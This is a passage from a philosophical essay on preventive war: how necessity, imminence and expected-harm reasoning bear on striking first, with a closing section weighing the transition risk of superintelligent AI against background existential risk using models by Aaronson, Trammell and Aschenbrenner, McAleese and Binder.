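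If the defender must choose the least harmful option that could work, he has to disarm her, even if the chance of success were only 0.1. If he may choose whatever works best, he may kill her even when disarming her has a 0.85 chance of success, so a gain of five percentage points justifies a death instead of a broken rib. Lazar rejects both rules and thinks the defender should compare the options in pairs, asking each time whether the extra protection from the more harmful option justifies the extra harm.

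Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second inflicts five more units of harm to avert only four more, so it is unnecessary, although it protects the victim better. On this account, judging proportionality means making the same comparison with doing no harm at all. The defender has to judge by the evidence a reasonable person would have in his place. If a hidden button under his desk would raise a barrier between him and his attacker, but he could not have known about it, shooting her may still be necessary.

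Lazar counts "morally weighted" harm, so harm to a culpable attacker counts for less than harm to her victim, while harm to a bystander is not discounted. Steinhoff's rule lets a victim take the safest course without running any extra risk for the attacker's sake. This comes close to discounting the attacker's interests completely, which Lazar finds implausible.

The same comparison works for timing if we treat waiting as an option. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an enemy will attack you next month. If he does, you will have an 80 per cent chance of saving yourself by killing him, and otherwise he will kill you. Waiting therefore leaves you with a 12 per cent risk of death and him with a 48 per cent risk. If you kill him today, your risk falls to zero and his rises to 100 per cent. This adds 52 percentage points to his risk to remove 12 from yours, which is justified only if his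 life counts for less than about a quarter of yours.

Now suppose that he is 95 per cent likely to attack, and you will have only a 10 per cent chance of stopping him if you wait. Waiting leaves you with an 85.5 per cent risk of death and him with a 9.5 per cent risk. Killing him today raises his risk by 90.5 points and lowers yours by 85.5, which is justified even if his life counts for almost as much as yours. Neither calculation depends on how soon the attack will come, which matters only because it usually affects the two probabilities.

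Defenders of the evidential view would hope to find this. But the answer also depends on how much the enemy's life counts, which depends on what he has done. We may discount his life heavily if he has bought a gun and written out his plans, but we have no reason to discount it at all if he is Ferzan's jealous husband. Anyone who uses Lazar's account to replace imminence with necessity therefore still has to address wrongdoing.

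Lazar also argues that uncertainty makes necessity harder to satisfy, as well as harder to judge. If the threat may be justified, or may not exist, the harm you inflict weighs more and the protection you gain weighs less. In an extreme case you may have to surrender or use nonviolent means, even if they are very unlikely to succeed. Soldiers usually know much less about the threat than someone facing a knife, so most killing in war would be unjustified by the standard for individuals. Lazar prefers to accept a more permissive standard for war. Someone less willing to accept one could use his argument against preventive wars in particular, since they depend on the least certain threats.

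On Lazar's account, a pandemic being years away is not in itself an objection to acting against it now. But harm to the people a drastic measure would put at risk counts in full, because they have done nothing to make it count for less. The measure's extra protection would also have to justify its extra harm compared with milder measures, such as faster vaccine development.

### Nearness and certainty

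Near threats tend to be more certain than distant ones, because next week is usually easier to predict than the next decade. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, separates nearness from certainty with two cases about invented states, Echoa and Echor. Echor has a 5 per cent chance of attacking in three days in the first case, and a 95 per cent chance of attacking in ten years in the second. In both, Echoa can repel the attack only by striking immediately.

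Vergara thinks that a strike would be wrong in the first case and justified in the second, and that the usual view implies the opposite. He proposes to redefine preemption as force against a highly certain threat, and prevention as force against an uncertain one, regardless of when the threat would arrive. He suggests that people care about imminence because of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "bias towards the near". We tend to care less about the further future, although its uncertainty is the only reason to do so. Vergara does not say how certain a threat has to be, but he points out that nobody has settled how near it has to be either.

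Vergara is right about distance, since it is difficult to see why the date should matter if two attacks are equally likely, equally harmful and equally hard to stop later. But certainty cannot fully replace imminence, because it covers only how likely an attack is. When an attack is three days away, we can infer that it is fairly likely and also that few alternatives remain. Both of Vergara's cases stipulate that Echoa must strike now or never. If Echoa instead had ten years in which to negotiate, find allies and fortify its border, a strike today would be wrong even if the attack were 95 per cent certain, because the strike would be unnecessary.

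The figure of 95 per cent is also hard to interpret, because what Echor does in ten years depends partly on what Echoa does in the meantime. To support a strike, the forecast has to hold even if Echoa tries everything short of war. If it only describes where things are heading now, Echoa may still be able to change the outcome.

Vergara's first case is also unfair to the usual view, which treats imminence as only one of the conditions for striking first. Few people would say that an attack with a 5 per cent chance of happening is about to begin, and proportionality would probably rule out the strike anyway, unless the attack would be enormous. A 5 per cent chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, while a 95 per cent chance of a raid that kills a hundred amounts to 95. Yet if certainty decides the matter, Echoa may strike to prevent the raid but not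 the larger attack.

One of his arguments counts against his verdict on Echor. He opposes acting on a 10 per cent risk of invasion partly because the other state has not yet violated anyone's rights. In the case where Echor will probably attack in ten years, it has not yet violated anyone's rights either, and some of the soldiers who would carry out the attack may still be at primary school.

### "Contextual" imminence

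Some governments have moved in the same direction while keeping the word "imminent". In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups, after discussions with officials from several states. The eighth lists factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent, including the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability and likely scale of the attack, and whether the attack is part of a continuing pattern. Another factor is the chance of a later opportunity to act effectively with less harm to others.

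The United States adopted this list in 2016, and Britain and Australia did so in 2017. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, calls the result "contextual imminence". On this approach, an attack may count as imminent long before it happens if the state will have no later chance to defend itself effectively, but not if peaceful means would stop it. O'Meara concludes that "imminent" then means little more than that force is necessary now, and adds no separate legal requirement. Lubell would keep imminence and necessity separate.

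Governments' reactions to Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 give some support to O'Meara's reading. Many objected that Israel faced no imminent attack. The United States said its own view rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means, which is an objection about necessity.

Critics fear that the new definition lets in preventive war "through the back door", as the legal scholar Victor Kattan puts it. O'Meara answers that a state must still identify a particular attack, and that this becomes harder the further off the attack is. Hostile speeches, or the possibility that a rival will one day acquire nuclear weapons, are not enough. But the American and British governments have both said that they need not know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, and the British Attorney General added that they will not always know when. An attack whose place,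 form and date are all unknown is hard to distinguish from a general threat. If a terrorist group never stops plotting, its attacks could be imminent for years, and O'Meara himself thinks this strains the idea of imminence to breaking point.

The evidence is often secret as well. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in Syria. The Prime Minister said there was clear evidence that Khan had been planning attacks on Britain, but the government did not publish it.

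Allhoff objects to an American legal paper on killing suspected terrorists, which treated the "relevant window of opportunity" as part of imminence. He argues that officials who stretch the word in this way should stop using it. His complaint is fair, because the public takes the word to mean that someone was about to attack, when officials may only mean that this was the best time to kill him.

### Oakley's three conditions

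In an April 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, calls imminence the wrong lens and reads three conditions into the Caroline formula. First, a state or armed group must have threatened or committed an armed attack, or "measures tantamount to one". Second, alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable. Third, the state must have sound intelligence that it needs to use force now to protect its "national security interests". He argues that these conditions constrain governments because a government has to produce a factual record for each and explain it in public.

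These conditions do exclude some wars. A state could not attack a peaceful neighbour merely because it was growing stronger, or start bombing while talks had a realistic chance of succeeding. A future pandemic would not meet the first condition, since nobody has threatened an armed attack.

But Oakley explains how a state can meet them. For the first, it can add up an adversary's support for proxy forces, its past attacks on ships or bases and its weapons programmes. If this has gone on for years, he says, the threshold "is not a difficult one to clear". For the second, the state can point to agreements the adversary broke, even if the latest talks ended just before the bombing. For the third, Oakley accepts a judgement that this is the last chance to prevent something much worse, even without intelligence that anyone is planning an attack.

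"National security interests" is a much broader phrase than "self-defence". In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not allow states to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its terms. In his earlier 2020 article, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oakley traces the phrase "national security interests" to Webster's remark that nations need self-defence for their "preservation". He concedes that in Webster's day the word "preservation" could make almost any violence look legal.

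Oakley's own example shows that the three conditions might exclude very little. In February 2018 John Bolton, who soon afterwards became President Trump's National Security Adviser, argued that the United States could lawfully strike North Korea first. Oakley replied in 2020 that a strike had not been necessary, since diplomacy had led to high-level talks and at least delayed any need for force. But he was judging with hindsight. In February 2018 a government lawyer could have cited North Korea's threats and missile tests, many failed agreements, and intelligence that its missiles would soon be able to reach American cities. On Oakley's reading, that evidence would have largely satisfied the conditions.

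Another useful test is whether we would accept the conditions if an adversary used them. McMahan recalls that the Bush administration defended the invasion of Iraq by citing its supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggression and its hostile rhetoric. Critics answered that all three were true of the United States, yet nobody in the administration thought this gave Iran or North Korea a right to attack it. Oakley's conditions have much the same problem. By January 2020 the United States had abandoned its nuclear agreement with Iran and killed an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani, and Iranian intelligence might easily have concluded that worse was to come. Americans could reply that only unjust threats count and that theirs are not unjust, but McMahan answers that most people think this about their own country.

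Oakley answers the worry that governments will invent a necessity whenever they want a war by saying that they could just as well invent an imminent attack. Some would, but a false claim of imminence is easier to expose than a false claim of necessity. After the United States killed Soleimani, President Trump said that the general had been plotting imminent attacks, and later that the targets were four American embassies. His Defence Secretary said that he had seen no evidence of a plot against four embassies. In its formal notice to the United Nations, the United States relied on a series of earlier attacks and did not claim that another was imminent.

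When a government says that an attack is days away, others can at least look for the troops, the orders or the plot. It would have been much harder to refute a claim that further diplomacy with Iran was impracticable, or that killing Soleimani was required to protect American interests. So even if imminence matters morally only as evidence of necessity, there is a good reason to keep it as a legal requirement.

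## The view that catastrophic threats should be judged by expected harm

If imminence is only a sign that force is necessary, a government might prefer to ignore imminence and judge the threat by the expected harm of the attack. A large enough threat could then justify force even if the attack was improbable or many years away.

Versions of this idea are much older than nuclear weapons. *Unsatisfying Wars* (Blum and Luban, 2014) quotes the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who thought the right to forestall a danger grew "in direct ratio" to its probability and seriousness. But Vattel also warned against attacking on "vague and uncertain suspicions", in a passage that *Doctrine or Doctrinaire* (Eckert and Mofidi, 2004) uses as its epigraph. He apparently did not think a danger's size could make up for a complete lack of evidence.

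### The Bush doctrine and the one percent doctrine

The best-known modern statement of this view is the American National Security Strategy of September 2002, published a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. In its introduction, President George W. Bush promised that the United States would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed".

The fifth chapter, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, argues for acting first. Deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union because Soviet leaders were cautious and both sides regarded nuclear weapons as a last resort. The administration thought that the leaders of "rogue states" would take more risks, and that terrorists who wanted to die and had no country to lose could not be deterred at all. Lawyers had often looked for visible signs of an imminent attack, such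 as an army massing at the border, but terrorists and rogue states could hide their weapons and use them without warning. The chapter concludes that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and the stronger the case for acting first.

This reasoning combines two arguments. The first is that hidden weapons give the victim no warning, so waiting for the usual signs may mean waiting too long. The second is that a larger threat justifies earlier action. Only the second is about expected harm. The first does little to support it, because being easy to hide does not make a weapon more likely to exist.

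Condoleezza Rice, the National Security Adviser, put both arguments into one sentence about Iraq: "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." Eckert and Mofidi take the doctrine to mean that a possible danger compels a strike, with or without solid evidence. Their reading is harsher than the text. The administration said there that it would not use force against every emerging threat, would weigh the consequences, and would always aim to eliminate a specific threat. But it never set a minimum probability, and without one these limits rule out very little.

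Vice-President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine" held that the government should treat even a 1 per cent chance of Osama bin Laden getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty, according to Blum and Luban, who cite a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind.

Treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty is inconsistent with the expected-harm view, though it sounds like a bold version of it. If a nuclear attack would kill 10 million people, a 1 per cent chance of that attack amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. A government that treats it as a certainty acts as though the figure were 10 million, and could defend a preventive war that killed nine million. It would also have no reason to deal with a 50 per cent threat before a 1 per cent threat, because it treats both as certain. And the chance of an attack was lower than the chance Cheney was talking about, because bin Laden might have obtained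 a weapon without managing to use it.

People still disagree about how much of the Bush doctrine survived. In 2016, after the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, set out the Obama administration's view of imminence, the law professor Jack Goldsmith called it virtually equivalent to Bush's. Daniel Bethlehem, whose list of factors the administration had adopted, replied that there was a big difference. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* supports Bethlehem's view, arguing that Bush had claimed a right to forestall attacks of relatively low probability and Obama had not. But Bethlehem's list leaves room for the expected-harm view, because it includes the probability and likely scale of the attack. *Retaliatory sovereignty* (Iruobe and Uhumuavbi, 2026), an article on Israel and Iran, finds that states claiming self-defence increasingly rely on predictive assessments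 of risk.

### Lawyers and economists on the costs of waiting

Some scholars wanted to change the law openly. In *Using Force*, John Yoo (2004) argued for a more flexible standard of self-defence, based less on when an attack was expected and more on how likely it was and how much harm it would do. Yoo, a former Justice Department lawyer under Bush, thought terrorism, rogue states and the easier availability of weapons of mass destruction had put too much strain on the fixed rules of the United Nations Charter. The political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain preferred to keep the word "imminence" and widen its meaning. According to Chatterjee's *Introduction* to a collection on the ethics of preventive war, she thought this could make prevention a real option in a dire emergency.

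The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, built an economic model of when states should use force against rogue states. They concluded that under certain conditions it may be right to extend self-defence to threats that are not imminent. This result counts against the view that the imminence rule must always produce the best outcome. But a government can't use it to determine whether the conditions hold in a particular case, which is usually what people are arguing about.

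The federal judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, put the case more bluntly in *Preventive War*, a blog post from December 2004. He denied that imminence should be an absolute condition of going to war and said that a nation should compare costs and benefits. He thought distance in time mattered partly because people may give future costs less weight than present ones, though he doubted that this was appropriate when the costs were not financial. It also mattered because the likelihood and size of a future attack are hard to estimate, as the failure to find weapons in Iraq had shown. He did not think this uncertainty was a compelling objection to preventive war. A country that fights a preventive war always acts on a probability of attack below one, since the enemy might have changed his mind.

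The sociologist Healy (2004), in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, quotes Posner's numerical example and suggests that Posner and Becker's blog must be a hoax. In the example, an enemy has a 0.5 probability of attacking once he has built up his forces, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so its expected cost is 50. If no less costly measure would reduce the danger, any preventive war that cost the victim less than 50 would be worth fighting.

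Posner counts costs and benefits "to the nation". Read literally, this means that the deaths of enemy civilians matter only if they cause trouble for the nation later. A war that killed 100,000 foreigners and 500 of the nation's own soldiers might then seem to do little harm. The expected-harm view doesn't require excluding foreigners, and any moral version of it has to count everyone.

In a second post, *Invading the Moon*, Healy shared a parody by a blogger called the Medium Lobster, who put the probability of an attack from the moon at five in a billion. The Medium Lobster argued that the case for striking first was strong because such an attack might wipe out the human race.

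The joke doesn't quite work if we count only people who are alive now, because five in a billion times eight billion is 40 expected deaths. But human extinction would also prevent later generations from living. If we count ten trillion future people equally with the living, the expected loss is about 50,000, and it grows without limit as we assume more future people. Blum and Luban call such cases "zero-infinity dilemmas", a term risk analysts use for a near-zero chance of an infinitely bad outcome. They consider expected value a very poor guide to these dilemmas. The usual alternative is to choose whatever avoids the worst outcome, but they point out that nobody followed that rule when building nuclear arsenals or choosing sites for reactors.

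### A worked example

Most of the threats that governments worry about are less extreme than this. Suppose that a hostile state is developing a new weapon, and that there is a 2 per cent chance it will one day use it to kill 10 million people. A preventive war would remove the danger but would itself kill 150,000. If *p* is the probability of the attack, *H* the number of people it would kill and *W* the number the war would kill, the simplest rule is to fight if

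*p* × *H* > *W*.

Here *p* × *H* is 0.02 × 10,000,000, or 200,000 expected deaths. That exceeds 150,000, so the rule favours war. The rule favours peace if the chance of an attack is below 1.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, for example, the expected deaths fall to 100,000.

No intelligence service can tell a 1 per cent threat from a 2 per cent threat. Even if it could watch a hundred similar states indefinitely, it would expect one attack at 1 per cent and two at 2 per cent, and chance could easily produce either number. Blum and Luban contrast this with insurance, where insurers have records of millions of drivers. A general staff has only a handful of past wars to study, and its enemy is trying to conceal his plans.

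The choice of period also matters. In Blum and Luban's example, a 10 per cent chance of attack each year becomes about an 80 per cent chance over fifteen years, if the years are independent. The choice can decide the case of the new weapon too. If the yearly chance of an attack is 0.2 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent over five years and about 2 per cent over ten. Two officials could agree about every fact and disagree about the war because one looked further ahead. A similar problem arises when guesses about background risk and transition risk are used to calculate when to launch superintelligent AI.

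The simple rule also assumes that the war will work and have no other effects. If the war only cuts the chance of an attack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it averts 100,000 expected deaths but kills 150,000 people. If it also has a 1 per cent chance of starting a wider war that kills 10 million, it causes another 100,000 expected deaths. A better rule would compare the reduction in expected harm with all the harm the war is expected to cause.

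The calculation so far counts every death equally, which moral accounts of defensive harm usually do not. Many of the 150,000 people killed would be civilians who had done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed, so killing them would need a lesser-evil justification. Nobody knows exactly how much more harm the war would then have to avert than it caused. If it had to be five times as much, the war would need to avert 750,000 expected deaths, and the chance of an attack would have to be at least 7.5 per cent. If everyone the war killed were a culpable aggressor, a chance below 1.5 per cent might be enough.

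A defender of the rule can fairly reply that a government that decides to wait is betting that the probability is low enough, even if it never estimates it. The rule is more useful when the answer is not close. If the chance of an attack were 30 per cent, the expected deaths would be three million, and modest errors in the other figures would not change the answer. But people argue about preventive war mostly when the chance looks small and the harm enormous, and then a small error in the probability can reverse the answer.

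### Supreme emergency

Walzer does not require an attack to be near before a state may strike first, but he does require imminence in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Churchill. This is a situation so desperate that a state may break even the rule against deliberately killing civilians. The danger must be both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people.

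His main example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when a Nazi victory looked close and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could seriously hurt Germany. Walzer thinks this might have justified bombing German cities for a time. The justification lapsed once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and Britain was no longer likely to lose, but most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that.

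It is unclear why someone who thought Nazism an extraordinary evil should care so much about how close its victory was. On the expected-harm view, the date of a Nazi victory should not matter in itself, any more than the date of Echor's attack. Walzer himself describes the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil".

The word "immeasurable" may explain why he needs imminence. If the evil has no measurable size, any chance of it could outweigh any crime, much as in the parody about the moon. Requiring imminence prevents this by giving the emergency an end as well as a beginning. Some state always has reason to fear destruction, so if the size of the danger were enough to lift the ban on killing civilians, the ban would hardly ever apply.

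Walzer does not hold to this consistently. He writes that supreme emergency has become a permanent condition in the nuclear age, although a permanent danger is not imminent in any ordinary sense. He also reluctantly accepts that states may deter a nuclear attack by threatening to kill the other side's civilians. He might answer that a successful threat kills nobody, whereas the bombers over Germany killed people every night they flew.

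He still has good reason to be stricter here than about a first strike. Israel's 1967 attack mainly hit an army that was threatening it, while the bombing of cities targeted people who mostly threatened nobody. In this respect, a risky measure against a future pandemic is closer to the bombing of cities, although those taking it would not be trying to kill anyone.

### The precautionary principle

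Environmental lawyers have argued about improbable disasters for decades, often in terms of the precautionary principle. This principle holds, roughly, that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. The Bush administration disliked the principle when European governments applied it to climate change or genetically modified crops. Yet Jonathan Wiener, a scholar of risk regulation, and Jessica Stern, who studies terrorism, argued in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006) that the administration's security strategy amounted to the same principle. The administration proposed to act on uncertain threats and put the burden on suspected states to show that they had no forbidden weapons.

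Wiener and Stern's main objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions create risks of their own. An invasion may remove one danger and add several others, so a government should compare all the risks it would reduce with all those it would create. For example, Blum and Luban say that military attacks on terrorists may provoke and recruit new enemies. If the principle means avoiding any course that might end in disaster, it rules out both invading and waiting, so it can't help a government choose between them.

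The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, thinks war and waiting are not symmetrical. He notes that nobody can list every possible outcome of a complicated project. Most surprises are unpleasant, so the outcomes people leave out are worse on average than the ones they think of, and their estimates are too optimistic. The error is larger for problems that are less well understood. War is among the least predictable things a government can do, whereas a few months of waiting will usually show whether the threat is growing or fading. The precautionary principle therefore favours waiting, even when a simple calculation slightly favours war.

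Quiggin applies this to March 2003, when the alternative to invading Iraq was to let the United Nations inspectors finish their work. Supporters of the war said the army could not fight in the summer heat, and waiting until autumn would keep too many troops on standby in Kuwait. Quiggin remarks that the soldiers would later have much preferred to spend the summer in Kuwait rather than Baghdad.

One reader, Will Ambrosini, objected that everything depends on which option we regard as the status quo. Quiggin thought the consequences of war were harder to predict, while Bush thought this was true of leaving Saddam Hussein in power. Another reader, "dsquared", attributed the asymmetry to reversibility instead, since a country that waits can still go to war later but can't undo a war it has started.

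Both points have some force, and how much depends on how long the wait would be. Quiggin's argument is strong when he compares a war with "a few months" of inspections. It would be weaker if the choice were between a war now and twenty years of watching a hostile state build missiles, because the effects of such a long wait are not well understood either and may not be reversible. An official who badly wants peace can also be too optimistic about how waiting will turn out.

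Quiggin makes an exception for threats "so clear and imminent" that the ordinary right of self-defence applies. This fits his argument, because when an attack is about to begin we know fairly well what will happen if we wait. Someone who cares only about consequences can therefore have a reason to keep the imminence requirement without appealing to aggression or rights.

### How much risk a state must tolerate

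The expected-harm view gives a government a reason to keep reducing its risk as long as doing so does more good than harm. Blum and Luban think a government must sometimes stop earlier. They write mainly about when a war must end, but they see this as the mirror image of when a preventive war may begin, since in both cases a state uses force to reduce its own danger and raises the danger to others. They argue that no state is entitled to zero risk, because it could usually achieve that only by transferring the risk to innocent people abroad.

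It is hard to say how much risk a state must accept. Blum and Luban first consider the level it lived with before the conflict, but they see no reason why a past level should have moral authority. They then consider the level people can bear without giving up normal life. That varies with what people are used to, so the Congolese would have to accept far more risk than the Swiss simply because they have had to before. Blum and Luban instead propose asking what risks people would find unbearable if they did not know which country they were going to live in. They call the resulting level "morally legitimate bearable risk", and hold that a state which has reached it may not raise outsiders' risk above that level to make itself safer still.

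Cheney's doctrine fails this test because a state may not claim a liberty that it would deny to others. The United States would never accept that another country could bomb its forces because of a 1 per cent chance of an American invasion. The war in Afghanistan may fail the test too. Blum and Luban assume that the United States was right to invade in 2001 and destroy al-Qaeda's bases. By the time they wrote, the threat from those bases was much smaller, but the war was still killing about 200 Afghan civilians a month.

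Blum and Luban add a rule of thumb they call minimum consistency. If a government demands far more safety from foreign enemies than from crime or disease, it should suspect its own motives. Murder and manslaughter killed around 15,000 people a year in the United States, while terrorism, excluding 2001, killed about 65 a year. Blum and Luban allow that people may reasonably fear an enemy more than a burglar. But they worry that foreigners bear much of the burden of a war on terrorism, whereas citizens have to pay for cleaner air or better defence against pandemics themselves. Under the same rule, a government may cite the chance of an attack over fifteen years only if it looks fifteen years ahead in its other policies.

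A state can often reduce its risk without harming anyone, for example by building shelters and warning systems. Blum and Luban would require it to invest in such defences before using force, so that it bears some of the cost itself. In *Risking aggression*, Matthew Beard goes further, arguing that preparation has to stop short of war altogether and that some risk of aggression is "the price for global peace".

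Blum and Luban's approach works best for frequent, moderate dangers such as bombings and border raids. They consider a risk bearable if people can carry on with everyday life without constant fear or onerous precautions, but a small chance of an enormous catastrophe may hardly disturb everyday life. During the Cold War, millions of people went to work and raised families even though the expected number of deaths from nuclear war was very large. By this test the risk might count as bearable, although few of them would have agreed to it if asked.

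## The view that AI risk may be accepted now to forestall later catastrophes

During the Cold War, nobody could offer a way to end the risk of nuclear war. Some people now think superintelligent AI could end most risks of that kind, for instance by helping governments avoid wars or by finding a treatment for a new disease before it spreads. If they are right, refusing to build it is also dangerous, because each year without it is another year in which something else might destroy us.

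The strongest version of this argument grants that AI might kill everyone, but compares that one-time risk with a risk that returns every year. A background risk of only 0.1 per cent a year adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. If launching AI carried a 2 per cent transition risk but ended that background risk, the risk avoided would match the risk taken after about twenty years. On this view, people shocked by the 2 per cent are accepting a larger risk that they have stopped noticing.

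### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI. In it he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something equally permanent) that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

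The 2 per cent was originally the risk Aaronson would accept in exchange for knowledge. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) presents it as a risk accepted in exchange for protection against other dangers, and Aaronson's post partly supports that reading. Aaronson describes himself as a long-standing pessimist about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy. He does not know whether AI can help with these crises, but he wants somebody to try.

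He also cites the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s as an example of caution that went wrong. They felt sure they were saving the world, but in his view they made nuclear power so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause the climate crisis.

Aaronson had not meant the 2 per cent as a forecast, though some readers took it as one. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained this and gave an actual forecast. He thought there was about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2 per cent even without AI. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

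These forecasts give little support for accepting the risk as a defensive measure. If AI is about as likely to destroy humanity as to save it, then building it would be expected to kill about as many people as it saves, and a lesser-evil justification requires it to save many more. Aaronson was not offering such a justification, and much of what he hoped for from AI had nothing to do with averting disasters. He may also have revised his forecasts. A later book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In a post named after the book, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did, and that the least he could do was "update".

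### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more systematic, economic argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They start with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage at which the risk is 0.1 per cent a year. If the stage lasts a hundred years, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to fifty years and cuts the total to nearly 5 per cent. In general, each level of technology contributes its yearly risk divided by the speed at which humanity passes through it.

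All this assumes that the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed of technological progress. So in the model, going faster either improves humanity's chance of survival or makes no difference to it. Stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe, because even a low yearly risk adds up if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

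They also argue that richer societies can afford to give up more for safety, which is a reason to expect the risk to fall. If governments respond well to this, risk first rises with technology and then declines, as some economists think pollution does. Even so, the gains from moving faster can be modest. In one of their simulations, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival, and leaping ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

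This result does not easily support hurrying superintelligent AI. It concerns speeding up all technology together, including vaccines and other protections, while speeding up AI alone may bring the danger forward without the remedies. It also works best for dangers that come from remaining at a certain level of technology. When the danger lies in taking the next step, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. If each step carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, taking the steps sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If haste makes each step more dangerous, the total risk rises, and a rushed launch of superintelligent AI looks like this kind of step. They add that none of this is an argument against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer in their model.

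The case for accepting AI risk now depends heavily on the hope that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should usually place less value on reducing it, because if the danger stays high, surviving one catastrophe mostly means living long enough to meet the next. An AI that stopped one pandemic but left every other danger in place would be worth much less than one that ended the perils for good.

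### What a year of delay costs

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that superintelligent AI launched in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. By the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, asteroids, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers together add about 0.003 per cent a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese thinks humanity could put off superintelligent AI for a thousand years if these were the only other dangers.

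The case for hurrying rests on the risks from technologies that do not exist yet, above all engineered pandemics. Again using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the risk from such technologies at about 8 per cent this century, not far below Ord's 10 per cent for AI. If AI comes first and goes well, it can help with the other risks, but if it comes last, humanity has to face each of them without its help and then face AI as well.

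McAleese says that putting AI first leaves less time to make it safe. Spread evenly over the century, the 8 per cent comes to 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of what he thinks a year of research would gain. He concludes that another year of delay would probably still help, although a delay of centuries would not. He would rather slow down all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. His estimates, which he calls very uncertain, are awkward for anyone who wants to treat haste as a kind of defence, because existing nuclear weapons hardly affect the result and most of the case for hurrying comes from weapons that nobody has built.

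### When to launch

McAleese's comparison does not show when to stop waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) cites a minimal model of that decision that Binder published in 2021. The model is simple enough to derive here.

Let *b* be the yearly background risk. Let *p* be the transition risk, which starts at *p*₀ and which safety research reduces at a steady rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*kt*). Assume that a successful launch ends the background risk completely and that a failed one kills everyone. The chance that humanity comes through both dangers is then

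e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that nothing else destroys humanity before the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting a little longer reduces the transition risk at the rate *kp*. It also exposes humanity to the background risk *b*, but this is a loss only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, which are a fraction 1 − *p* of the total. The best time to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal:

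*kp* = *b*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *b*/(*b* + *k*).

This is a ceiling on acceptable transition risk, above which humanity does better to wait. Suppose safety research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year (*k* = 10 per cent). The ceiling is then about 1 per cent if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and about 9 per cent if it is 1 per cent a year. Starting from a transition risk of 20 per cent, the wait is about 30 years with the lower background risk and 8 years with the higher one.

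An immediate launch would give humanity an 80 per cent chance. Waiting for the right moment raises this to 96 per cent if the background risk, *b*, is 0.1 per cent, but only to 84 per cent if it is 1 per cent, because a catastrophe is more likely during the wait. A government that counts its own defeat in war as a catastrophe will use a higher *b* than humanity as a whole should, so it will want to launch sooner.

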